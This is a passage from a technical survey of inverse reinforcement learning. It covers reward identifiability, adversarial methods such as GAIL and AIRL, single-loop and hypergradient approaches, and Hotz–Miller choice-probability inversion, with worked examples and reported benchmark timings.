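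Rolland and colleagues also tried this on a grid of 100 squares, where the agent sometimes slipped to a random neighbouring square. Watching one expert who slipped 20% of the time and another who slipped 40% of the time was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Watching two experts with different discount factors on the same grid was also enough. In both cases the experts had exactly the same reward and planned without error, which is unlikely for two real people. One person whose surroundings change may be a safer source of data. The change has to be substantial, because small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can become large errors in the reward when the two environments are nearly alike.

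Observing an agent in more environments cannot reveal how much it values things it cannot influence. If an agent enjoys sunshine but has no effect on the weather, its choices will never show how much it enjoys it. Rolland and colleagues prove that any such variable prevents full recovery of the reward. Behaviour in a new environment can still be predicted in some cases. On a grid where wind blew the agent about, four experts facing different wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern, although the reward remained unidentified. The general condition for such prediction is that observing an expert in the new environment would add no information about the reward beyond what the earlier experts had given.

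Knowing the form of the reward also helps identify it. In a 400-state model of a firm's investment, behaviour in two environments was not enough to identify the reward because a productivity variable was outside the firm's control. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that profit was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), behaviour in the same two environments determined the weights exactly.

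### States the agent never visits

The analysis so far has assumed that the observer knows the choice probabilities in every state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, when this assumption fails, the observer can recover the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in states the agent never visits. An agent that starts without keys cannot reach about a third of the maze's 20,480 states, so any reward in those states fits its behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless unless the states become reachable, for example because someone leaves a spare key in the maze.

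A Boltzmann-rational agent has a nonzero chance of taking any action, including mistakes a perfect agent would never make, so with unlimited data it would visit every state it could reach. In practice, it may almost never visit some of them. If reaching a state takes ten mistakes in a row, each with probability 0.01, the agent makes all ten about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

### Posteriors and point estimates

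Bayesian methods can quantify this ignorance. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same likelihood, so their relative plausibility is the same in the posterior as in the prior. Suppose that, given the choice probabilities in the two rooms, the observer's prior makes V(A) − V(B) normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Its 95% interval for the chance of switching in A with the door blocked then runs from 0.30 to 0.96. More observation with the door open would not narrow this interval.

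An observer who reports only table 2 would give the chance as 0.75, with no sign that 0.30 was also plausible. More data would make this estimate more precise but no more likely to be right. The same caution applies to other rules for choosing one reward. For example, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a reward by least squares and proves how quickly the estimate approaches that reward, which may not be the agent's.

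A posterior can also hide the problem, since it may be narrow because the prior strongly favours rewards near zero, not because of the behaviour. An alternative is to report the whole set of rewards that fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several imperfect demonstrators, given a limit on how far each one falls short of the best possible return. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set, but a constant reward always stays in it, so choosing a single useful reward still requires a further rule.

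An observer choosing among three gems avoids the ambiguity because each candidate reward leads to different behaviour and no two differ only by shaping. The list of candidates supplies the missing information by specifying the reward for each goal in every state. The posterior over the gems carries no information about whether the agent also dislikes using keys or enjoys walking through a particular room. The behaviour alone also can't show whether an unexpected detour reflects such a preference or a flaw in the agent's planning.

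## Planning partially or over fewer states

One way to reduce the nested loop's computation is to plan less inside it. An observer can concentrate on states near the demonstrations, plan only a few steps ahead, or update the reward before the planner has finished. These shortcuts do not remove the ambiguity of potential shaping, and some also lose information that the observer could have extracted from the same behaviour by planning fully.

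### Changing fewer rewards

Michini and How leave the planner alone and, as described earlier, mostly change the rewards of states similar to those the expert visited. They measure similarity with a kernel, a function that is large when two states are alike. On the 225-state grid, similarity falls with distance:

$$k(s,s') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each step of the sampler goes as follows:

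1. Draw a state at random. Keep it with a probability proportional to its total similarity to the states in the demonstrations, and otherwise draw again.
2. Raise or lower the reward of that state by δ.
3. Solve the MDP for the new reward, starting from the old policy.
4. Accept or reject the new reward using the usual ratio of posterior probabilities, raised to a power that grows during the run.

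The choice of states does not in itself bias the sampler, because the chance of picking a state doesn't depend on the current reward. A long enough run would still sample from the correct posterior, but that run can be very long. With σ = 0.1, a square next to the expert's path has a similarity of e⁻⁵⁰ to its neighbour on the path, so the sampler in effect never changes that square's reward, which stays at the most probable value under the prior. With σ = 1, the similarity is 0.61, and it falls to 0.01 three squares from the path.

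The power in step 4 does change the answer. It starts at 25 and grows by one every 50 proposals. At 25, the sampler accepts a reward half as plausible as the current one about once in 33 million attempts. The sampler therefore becomes a search for one good reward, and the spread of its samples no longer measures how uncertain the observer should be.

The test counted how many of the expert's 5,000 recorded actions disagreed with the optimal policy for the current reward. PolicyWalk levelled off at about 500 disagreements. Raising the ratio to a power reached that level roughly three times as fast. Adding the kernel produced the tenfold saving described earlier and halved the final number of disagreements. That is close to the best possible, because the simulated expert acted at random 5% of the time, so even the true reward would leave about 190. The narrow kernel settled sooner than the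 wide one but ended with more disagreements.

Every proposal still needs a full solve, so the saving is a constant factor. It would cut the 90 years estimated earlier for a building with 30 binary features to nine.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes another method by the same two researchers, which splits the demonstrations into pieces and explains each piece with a simpler reward. In the simplest version, each piece has a single subgoal, a state with a positive reward. If the observer considers only visited states as subgoals, it can solve one MDP for each of them in advance, and the sampler then needs no further planning, however long it runs. A recording of 20 actions visits at most 21 states, so it requires at most 21 solves. However, the observer can never infer a goal that the agent failed to reach. If an agent wanted the red gem but locked itself out of reaching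 it, the observer would infer that it wanted something else.

### Planning over a short window

Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the planning itself. Engineers often control machines by planning a few steps ahead, taking the first action and then planning again. Xu and colleagues put this kind of planner inside the loop. They work with costs, which are negative rewards, and use a simulator of the environment. At each time step, the learner does the following:

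1. From the current state, generate many random sequences of K actions, centred on the existing plan, and run each one in the simulator.
2. Give each sequence a weight that falls exponentially with its cost.
3. Adjust the cost function so that the states the expert visited over the next K steps become cheaper, and the states in the weighted sample become dearer.
4. Average the sequences using the weights, take the first action of the result, and move on.

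Step 3 is much like the maximum-entropy gradient, applied to a short stretch of the demonstration. The amount of computation depends on the number and length of the sequences, and no step runs through a table of states. In a driving game where each state is a 96-by-96-pixel image, the method achieved 40% of the expert's return, compared with 9% for the best of three competing methods.

The window length K, the number of steps the method looks ahead, controls how much it gives up. Xu and colleagues varied K on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in a 1,000-step task where the expert scores about 3,220. With K = 5, the score quickly reached about 1,100 and stayed there. With K = 20, it passed 3,000 in under a million simulator steps and ended at 3,072. With K = 100, it ended only slightly higher, at 3,083, and took more than ten million simulator steps to pass 3,000.

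A window that is too short can also distort the inferred reward. In the two-door example, the agent unlocks a door, steps through and picks up the gem. A planner that looks two actions ahead stops before the pickup, so under the true reward it rates both doors equally. To explain why the agent chose the left door, the learner has to attach a reward to the door or to the room behind it. The same distortion inflated the estimated running costs when Rust's model assumed that Zurcher ignored the future. A reward learned this way includes some of the value of later states, and may lead to poor choices by a planner with a different window. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the learned cost may be tied to the optimiser that produced it.

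They also prove a bound on how errors accumulate. Suppose that at every time step the planned sequences differ from the expert's by less than ε, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). Then over a task of T steps,

$$D_{TV}(p_{\text{expert}},\, p_{\text{learner}}) < T\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

The left-hand side is the total variation distance between the distributions of states that the expert and the learner visit. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. The bound grows linearly with T, whereas the standard bound for behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, grows with T².

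The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the distance limits the average extra cost per step, and summing that over T steps introduces another factor of T. The condition on ε is also strict. For a task of 1,000 steps, the bound gives no guarantee unless ε is below two millionths.

### Starting from the expert's states

Xu and colleagues' method requires a simulator that can return to each state along the learner's path. In theory, the saving is larger if the simulator can also start from the expert's states.

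When there are too many states to list in a table, a planner usually learns by trial and error, and it can spend most of its time searching for the reward. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the problem with a tree in which the expert turns left at every step. While the reward is still being learned, a candidate reward function may wrongly place a +1 on some other leaf, and the planner has to find that leaf to respond optimally. With two actions and 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ leaves to search.

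*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that the number of environment interactions standard IRL methods need can grow exponentially with episode length. With |A| actions and episodes of T steps, there are problems in which these methods need at least order |A|ᵀ interactions even to learn a policy whose return falls short of the expert's by no more than half the maximum possible return.

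The demonstrations already show which states are worth visiting, so Swamy and colleagues start the learner there. One of their two algorithms works backwards through the episode:

1. Put the learner in a state the expert reached at the last step, try random actions, and choose a policy for that step.
2. Go back one step. Put the learner in a state the expert reached at that point, try a random action, and then follow the policies already chosen until the episode ends.
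3. Choose the policy for this step that comes closest to the expert's return under the reward that separates them most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the first step of the episode has a policy.

Each round has to settle only one action per state, because the later policies are fixed. The number of interactions per round is at most of order

$$\frac{T^3|A|^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi||F|}{\delta}$$

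Here ε is the permitted error, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and |Π| and |F| are the numbers of policies and rewards considered. There are T rounds, so the total is polynomial in T, whereas for the standard methods it can be exponential in T.

The improvement comes with a weaker guarantee. The learner's return can fall short of the expert's by up to ε̄T², where ε̄ is the average error per round, and Swamy and colleagues show that a gap this large can occur. With standard IRL, the gap grows only linearly with T. The guarantees differ because the learner practises from the expert's states. If it makes a mistake early in a real episode, it may reach a state it has never practised from and do badly for the rest of the episode.

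Because of the T², long tasks need a very small ε, which reduces the saving. Suppose there are two actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an average loss of 0.1 per step is acceptable. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, the new bound for 100 steps is about 4 × 10¹⁴ interactions, compared with 10³⁰ for the old one. For 20 steps it is about 3 × 10¹⁰, compared with 10⁶. By these formulas, expert resets reduce the number of interactions only for tasks longer than around 40 steps.

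In practice, Swamy and colleagues mix the two approaches, starting some episodes from expert states and the rest from the task's usual starting states. They tested this on five simulated robot tasks with 25 demonstrations each. On four of the tasks, it found good policies much faster than a strong standard method. Starting half the episodes from expert states worked best for walking robots, and starting all of them there worked best in mazes, where exploration is hard.

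The extra access is a serious limitation outside a simulator, because nobody can put a household robot, let alone a person, into an arbitrary state thousands of times. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) gets some of the benefit without resets. It copies the expert's recorded transitions into the learner's memory, so the learner can estimate the value of the expert's states before reaching them. It also uses the expert's next action when estimating the value of the next state. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested copying the transitions on four simulated robots and reports that the learner reached 90% of the expert's performance after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps in the environment.

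Resets also weaken the test of each candidate reward. Suppose a candidate gives 1 for the expert's leaf and 2 for a leaf that requires several right turns. A complete planner would find the second leaf, and the observer could reject the candidate because an expert with that reward would not have kept turning left. A learner that starts on the expert's path and deviates for one action at a time may never find that leaf, in which case the observer keeps the candidate. This does little harm to imitation, which only requires matching the expert. But an observer who wants the reward itself may end up with one that is badly wrong away from the expert's path, and the Q-values used in the Boltzmann formula may not be optimal.

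### Learning the reward and the policy together

The other way to reduce planning is to stop before it is finished. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, starts from the maximum-entropy gradient, the expert's average feature counts minus the model's. It estimates the model's counts from trajectories of a policy that is still in training. To correct for this, it weights each trajectory by the exponential of its reward, divided by the policy's probability of producing it. The correction works if the policy already produces high-reward trajectories fairly often; otherwise, a few of them get nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes very noisy. Xu and colleagues add that the method relies on simplifications such as treating the dynamics as locally linear.

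Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed in 2016, is the best-known method of this kind. It trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to estimate the probability D(s, a) that a state and action came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner then takes a few training steps towards actions with a high D. Training alternates between the two, and neither has to converge before the other is updated.

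If the expert and the learner contribute equal amounts of data, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p_{\text{expert}}(s,a)}{p_{\text{expert}}(s,a) + p_{\text{learner}}(s,a)}$$

where each p is the share of time spent taking action a in state s. Consider the two-room agent from the last section, which switches rooms with probability 0.75 in A and 0.5 in B. Over a long run it spends 40% of its time in A. Here is how the best discriminator scores it against a learner that still chooses at random:

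| | Stay in A | Switch in A | Stay in B | Switch in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's share of time | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Learner's share of time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)) | −0.92 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The learner responds by staying in A less often. Once it matches the expert, the two rows of shares are the same, D is ½ everywhere and all the log-odds are zero. The discriminator therefore provides less information about the reward as the imitation improves. An agent given a reward of zero everywhere would choose at random, so an observer couldn't reproduce the expert's behaviour from the final discriminator. Stopping earlier doesn't solve the problem, because the scores in the table depend on the learner as much as on the expert. Kang describes GAIL as an imitation algorithm and not a way to recover rewards.

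### When adversarial training recovers a reward

Adversarial IRL, or AIRL, changes the discriminator so that something useful remains at the end. Fu, Luo and Levine developed it, and it is the method that taught the disabled four-legged robot to crawl. The discriminator has the form

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

where π is the learner's current policy. The function g is meant to be the reward, and h absorbs potential shaping. When the learner matches the expert, D is again ½, but now this means that f equals log π(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's choice probability. If f could be any function, the final score for the two-room agent would be table 2 of the last section, the trivial reward that only copies the agent's choices. Everything therefore depends on whether f splits into g and h in only one way.

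Sometimes it does. Suppose an agent cares only about which of the two rooms it is in, and being in B is worth 2 ln 3, or about 2.20, more than being in A. With γ = 0.5 and α = 1, it chooses to be in B next with probability 0.75, whichever room it is in now. The split follows in two steps:

1. From A, the score for moving to B is ln 0.75 and the score for staying is ln 0.25. Both contain g(A) − h(A), so the difference, ln 3, must equal γ[h(B) − h(A)]. Hence h(B) − h(A) = 2 ln 3.
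2. Ending up in B has the same score from either room, so g(A) − h(A) = g(B) − h(B). Hence g(B) − g(A) is also 2 ln 3, which is the true difference in reward.

Kang proves that AIRL recovers the reward up to an additive constant under four conditions, and explains what goes wrong without each of them:

- **The reward depends only on the state.** If g may depend on the action as well, any h will do, because g can absorb the difference. The two-room agent in the table above has no state-only reward, so AIRL cannot recover its reward at all.
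- **Each action has a certain outcome.** The score f depends on the state the agent happens to reach, but log π(a | s) does not. When outcomes are random, the two may never be equal. Replacing h(s′) with its average over outcomes removes this mismatch, but the split is then unique only if the transitions vary enough between actions.
- **The states are connected in a particular way.** Link two states whenever the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. These links must join all the states into one network, and every state must be reachable in one step from somewhere. The agent that alternates between black and white squares fails this test, because no link joins a black square to a white one.
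- **Training reaches an exact equilibrium.** The learner must match the expert, and the discriminator must be flexible enough to represent the best possible classifier.

Failing to reach equilibrium can cause a large error. Suppose the expert is the agent that prefers room B, and the discriminator is fully trained while the learner still chooses at random. The expert spends 75% of its time in B and the learner 50%. The discriminator's best score is log π_expert(a | s) plus the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's and the learner's time in state s. The extra term depends only on the state, so it becomes part of g. The estimated advantage of B becomes 3 ln 3, or 3.30, which is 1.5 times the true value.

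Equilibrium can also be hard to reach, since adversarial training is often unstable. In noise-free tests by Xu and colleagues, who tuned every method separately, AIRL earned about 1% of the expert's return on Hopper and none on a two-legged walker, while GAIL earned 82% on Hopper and 50% on the walker. Even when training succeeds perfectly, AIRL learns only the choice probabilities, plus whatever its assumptions add. An observer could estimate those probabilities with an ordinary classifier.

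### A single loop with a guarantee

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, drop the discriminator and alternate between the policy and an explicit reward r(s, a; θ). The aim is to maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions under the soft-optimal policy π_θ. With α = 1, the log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Over a whole trajectory, the discounted sum of these terms comes to the trajectory's return minus the value of its starting state, on average. Differentiating gives

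$$\nabla L(\theta) = E_{\text{expert}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\right] - E_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\right]$$

For a reward that is linear in known features, this is the expert's discounted feature counts minus the model's. A nested method would find π_θ before every reward step. Zeng and colleagues instead repeat four cheaper operations:

1. Compute the soft Q-values of the current policy under the current reward.
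2. Make the new policy's action probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these Q-values.
3. Take one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy.
4. Move θ by a small step in the direction given by the difference between their sums in the formula above.

The second average should come from π_θ, but it comes from an unfinished policy instead. Suppose the reward for the maze is already correct, and a finished planner would match the expert's discounted count of 0.39 for the red gem. The gradient for red should then be zero. If the unfinished policy wanders and its count is only 0.30, the estimated gradient is 0.09, and the method raises the reward for red even though the difference comes from poor planning. Averaging over more trajectories reduces the noise in this estimate but does not remove the bias.

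The bias is smaller when the reward changes less between policy steps. For a fixed reward, each policy step multiplies the error in the Q-values by at most γ. If each reward update adds at most d to that error, the error settles at no more than γd/(1 − γ), which is 9d for γ = 0.9 and 99d for γ = 0.99. Halving the reward step halves this bound, and a higher γ requires smaller reward steps to keep the bound the same.

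Zeng and colleagues use this idea in their proof. For a run of K rounds, they make the reward step proportional to 1/√K. The average gap between the current policy and π_θ and the average squared gradient then both shrink at a rate of 1/√K. The bias and the gradient therefore vanish in the limit, but slowly. Cutting the policy gap tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds, and cutting the gradient tenfold takes ten thousand times as many. If the reward is linear in its parameters, the limit is the best-fitting reward. For a neural network, they prove only convergence to a point where the gradient is zero.

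The proof assumes exact Q-values in the first operation, but in practice these usually have to be approximated with a few training steps. It also assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy. The maze violates this assumption because the agent can never get a used key back.

How much computation the single loop saves depends on the planner it replaces. With a table of states, evaluating one policy is already a full round of policy iteration, which typically converges in only five to ten rounds. The saving per reward step is then at most about tenfold, and taking smaller reward steps may offset some of it. The saving can be far larger when the planner would have to train a neural network for hours on each candidate reward. Zeng and colleagues also report that their learned rewards for simulated robots trained better policies in altered environments than rewards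 from competing methods did.

### Differentiating through the planner

Another approach is to finish the planning but get more information from each solve. A small change in the reward would slightly shift the optimal policy, which would change how well the policy fits the expert's behavior. The hypergradient is the derivative of that fit with respect to the reward, accounting for the shift in the optimal policy. An observer who can compute it may need fewer reward updates, and so fewer solves.

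The most computationally demanding step is solving a system of linear equations with a matrix of second derivatives, which has one row and one column for each policy parameter. For a policy network with 10,000 parameters, the matrix has 100 million entries. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this matrix is proportional to the policy's Fisher information matrix when the planner has solved its problem exactly. A program can estimate the Fisher matrix from sampled trajectories, using only first derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities. Their method then compresses the Fisher matrix into a sketch, a running summary with a few dozen rows. With 64 rows, the sketch for the same network has 640,000 entries.

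The measured savings are much smaller than those counts suggest, because the matrix accounts for only part of the time and memory used. On a standard continuous control problem, a sketch with 32 rows reduced peak memory by a factor of 1.28 and ran 1.04 times as fast as the full matrix. A sketch with 64 rows saved slightly more memory but ran slower than the full matrix. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, a small sketch ran 1.29 times as fast but saved no memory.

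Sevriukov and colleagues also compared their method with the single loop, giving each 24 hours of training. All the methods balanced the pole perfectly. On the continuous problem, the expert's return was −23.2, compared with −25.4 for a policy trained on the single loop's reward and −28.6 for one trained on the sketched method's reward. The sketched method's reward ranked trajectories better, with a rank correlation with the true reward of 0.97, compared with 0.91 for the single loop's. The sketched method also needed about a tenth as many reward updates to reach similar performance, but each update included a nearly complete solve.

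The theory gives little reason to expect a large advantage. When the solution is exact and the policy is flexible enough to represent it, as the Fisher identity requires, the hypergradient equals the simple difference of averages used by Zeng and colleagues, up to a constant factor. Any benefit must come from how the two estimates behave with limited samples or when the planner stops just short of the optimum.

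## Reading the reward off observed choices

The methods in the last section all improve a candidate reward by planning with it, at least partially. Repeated planning also limited most economists in the early 1990s to very simple models. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoided it by using the agent's choice probabilities, which contain most of the solution to the planning problem the agent has already solved.

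### From choice probabilities to rewards

Take a Boltzmann-rational agent with soft Q-values and α = 1, and write V(s) for the log-sum-exp of its Q-values in state s. The probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Taking logarithms and comparing two actions in the same state gives

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

If the agent takes action a three times as often as action b, the Q-value of a is higher by ln 3. Hotz and Miller prove that choice probabilities also determine these differences for other known shock distributions, although the formula is rarely as simple as in the Gumbel case.

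The differences leave one unknown per state, the level V(s). An anchor action a₀, whose reward g(s) the observer knows, supplies it:

1. The Boltzmann formula gives Q(s, a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀ | s).
2. The soft Bellman equation gives Q(s, a₀) = g(s) + γE[V(s′) | s, a₀].
3. Setting the two equal gives

$$V(s) = g(s) - \log \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_0)\,V(s')$$

The equation is linear in V because it contains no maximum or log-sum-exp, and there is one such equation for each state. It has the same form as the equation for evaluating the policy of always taking the anchor action. Once V is known, the reward of every other action is log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a].

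The two-room agent stays with probability 0.25 in A and 0.5 in B, and γ = 0.5. If staying is the anchor action and pays nothing, the whole computation takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
V(A) &= -\ln 0.25 + \tfrac12 V(A) = \ln 16, \qquad V(B) = -\ln 0.5 + \tfrac12 V(B) = \ln 4\\
r(A,\text{switch}) &= \ln 0.75 + \ln 16 - \tfrac12 \ln 4 = \ln 6\\
r(B,\text{switch}) &= \ln 0.5 + \ln 4 - \tfrac12 \ln 16 = -\ln 2
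\end{aligned}$$

These are the rewards in table 1. The observer never guessed a reward and tested it.

Some anchor actions make the system of equations even easier to solve. Hotz and Miller studied contraceptive choices among white married couples in the 1975 National Fertility Survey in the United States. In each period, a couple could choose no contraception, a temporary method, or sterilisation. Sterilisation ends the decision problem, so its value follows directly from the couple's existing children, and the observer needs choice probabilities only one period ahead. In Rust's bus problem, replacing the engine resets the mileage, so replacement has the same Q-value K at every mileage and V(x) = K − log π(replace | x). Many problems have no action that ends them. *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) extended the approach to these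 problems by simulating the agent's future choices.

### The data this requires

The example gave the exact choice probabilities, but a real observer has to estimate them. Suppose the agent visits room A eight times and stays once instead of the expected twice, which happens more than a quarter of the time. The estimated probability of staying is then 0.125, V(A) is ln 64, and the reward for switching in A is 3.33 instead of 1.79. The error also spreads to B, where the reward for switching falls from −0.69 to −1.39 even if the estimates for B are exact. One time in ten, the agent doesn't stay on any of the eight visits, and the formula can't be evaluated because it requires the logarithm of zero.

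The errors are larger for patient agents. When the anchor action leaves the state unchanged, the formula multiplies any error in log π(a₀ | s) by 1/(1 − γ). If the agent takes the anchor action on one in a hundred visits to a state, the observer needs about 9,900 visits to estimate this logarithm with a standard error of 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the standard error of the state's value is then 1.

The observer needs such estimates for every state that enters the equations. In the couples' problem, a state includes the full history of births, because the ages of the children matter. If a birth can occur in each of 20 periods, there are about 2.1 million possible histories, including those that cover fewer periods. Hotz and Miller acknowledge that any real sample will contain few or no observations of some histories. They suggest smoothing, which estimates the choices in one state from those in similar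 states. Smoothing introduces a bias, which they remove by combining several smoothed estimates.

Hotz and Miller's method also needs transition probabilities, as does Rust's. Rust's algorithm computes what the agent would do in states that nobody has observed, so it may work with records that cover only the first few periods of a problem, whereas Hotz and Miller need a sample of all the histories that could occur. They also assume that the records include every lasting influence on the agent's choices. For instance, a worker's private opinion of a job would affect both current and later decisions, and observed frequencies would mix workers who hold different opinions.

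The inversion therefore reduces the computational burden but requires enough data to estimate the choice probabilities. In the maze, 20 recorded actions would leave nearly all of these probabilities unknown.

### Rewards with few parameters

When the reward has only a few parameters, such as the two in the bus model, the observer can use the estimated probabilities in a more forgiving way. The agent's values also satisfy

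$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\right]$$

The term −log π(a | s) is the average shock to an action in the cases where the agent chooses it. It is large for rare actions, because the agent takes them only when the shock makes them unusually attractive. The equation is again linear in V, and its matrix depends on the choice and transition probabilities but not on θ.

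If the reward is a weighted sum of k features, the observer can solve the system k + 1 times, once for each feature and once for the shock term. The values for any weights are then a weighted sum of these solutions. In the bus problem, this means solving three systems of 90 equations with the same matrix. The observer still searches for the weights that make the recorded actions most likely, but can test each candidate without solving the system again.

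This version is much less sensitive to errors in the choice probabilities. In the two-room example with the rewards in table 1, putting the wrong probability of staying, 0.125, into the equation gives V(A) = 2.71 instead of 2.77, whereas the anchor formula gave 4.16. The agent's true policy already maximises the right-hand side, so a small error of size ε in the probabilities changes the values only by an amount of order ε². The benefit disappears if the reward has as many free parameters as there are choice probabilities, because the best-fitting reward then reproduces the observed frequencies.

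Rust's estimator maximises the full likelihood, so it is the natural standard for precision. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) prove in *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm* that an estimator of the Hotz–Miller type has the same distribution as Rust's in very large samples. Precision is therefore lost only in smaller samples, where the loss can be considerable. The same two parameters govern the choices at every mileage, so Rust's method can use observations at one mileage to help predict choices at another, whereas raw frequencies treat each mileage separately.

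Iteration can recover the lost precision. In Aguirregabiria and Mira (1999), *Swapping the Nested Fixed-Point Algorithm*, the observer repeats three steps:

1. Evaluate the current estimate of the policy, starting with the observed frequencies.
2. Find the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most likely, given those values.
3. Compute the choice probabilities that the fitted model implies, and use them as the next estimate of the policy.

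Swapping Rust's two loops puts the search over rewards inside and the policy update outside. One round gives a Hotz–Miller-type estimator, and repeating the rounds until nothing changes gives Rust's estimator. The full procedure needs significantly fewer policy iterations than Rust's algorithm. In experiments with actual and simulated data, a second round improved precision greatly, but continuing to maximum likelihood added little more.

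The iteration converges to Rust's answer if its first estimate of the policy is close enough to the true policy, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021).

### Measured speed

Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017) introduced the method to IRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* and compared it with maximum-entropy IRL on grids where wind sometimes blew the agent off course. They also tested it on Objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects, where a neural network has to learn how the reward depends on the distances to certain colours. Sanghvi and colleagues later ran similar tests that included the iterated version. The table gives some of their running times in seconds.

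| Test | States | Maximum-entropy IRL | Iterated method | Single round | Speedup, single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, grid | 1,024 | 584 | – | 271 | 2.2 |
| Sharma and colleagues, grid | 16,384 | 15,062 | – | 3,119 | 4.8 |
| Sharma and colleagues, Objectworld | 1,024 | 9,116 | – | 1,580 | 5.8 |
| Sanghvi and colleagues, Objectworld | 1,024 | 639 | 31 | 14 | 46 |
| Sanghvi and colleagues, Objectworld | 4,096 | 10,699 | 341 | 104 | 103 |
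| Sanghvi and colleagues, Mountain Car | 10,000 | 4,196 | 589 | 194 | 22 |

The two groups report quite different speedups on Objectworld grids of the same size. One likely reason is that at every step of the search, Sharma and colleagues still predict which states the learner will visit. Sanghvi and colleagues compute the visits from the estimated policy once per round and use matrix multiplication after that.

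The comparison also depends on the discount factor. As Sharma and colleagues raised it, the running time of maximum-entropy IRL grew almost exponentially, while that of their own method barely changed. Both running times still depend on the number of states, because both implementations work with a full table. A general matrix inversion takes time of order |S|²·⁴, which grows faster than the time for one sweep of value iteration.

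In the same experiments, Sharma and colleagues' method needed more demonstrations than maximum-entropy IRL. On Objectworld, it needed about 40 to match the expert, compared with about 20. On a grid divided into regions with separate rewards, both methods did poorly with fewer than 20 demonstrations and well with more than 60, but maximum-entropy IRL was clearly better in between.

Sanghvi and colleagues studied when this gap appears. In one test, three features (path, obstacle and goal) described the whole map. Maximum-entropy IRL did well with few demonstrations, because it needs only the average feature counts and every avoided obstacle provides evidence about all the others. The single-round and iterated methods both did poorly until they had more data, so iterating did not make up for a bad first estimate. In Mountain Car, where a car must climb out of a valley, the researchers removed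 this advantage by giving every state its own feature. All three methods then needed about 400 demonstrations. The faster methods are therefore most useful when data are plentiful or when the features would not help pool data across states.

### Classification and regression

A table of frequencies is no use when states are images or long lists of measurements, but a classifier can learn to predict the agent's action from the state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* builds a method called GenPQR on this idea. The logarithm of the cloned policy is already a reward that fits the behaviour, as in table 2 of the two-room example, so the rest of the method only has to convert it to the normalisation the observer wants, given by the weights μ(a | s) and target g(s) introduced earlier. The steps are:

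1. Train a classifier on the recorded states and actions, and let û(s, a) be the logarithm of its predicted probability.
2. Start with Q̂ = 0. For every recorded transition, compute the target û(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a′ | s′) Q̂(s′, a′).
3. Fit a regression that predicts the targets from s and a, use it as the new Q̂, and repeat from the second half of step 2.
4. Set the reward to r̂(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Σ μ(b | s) Q̂(s, b) + g(s).

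For the two-room agent with staying as the anchor, the regressions settle at −ln 16 for staying in A and ln 0.375 for switching. The difference is ln 6, as before. The observer needs no transition model, because the regression averages over the next states that followed similar actions. The number of regressions needed depends on γ, because the error from stopping early shrinks by a factor of γ per round, as in value iteration.

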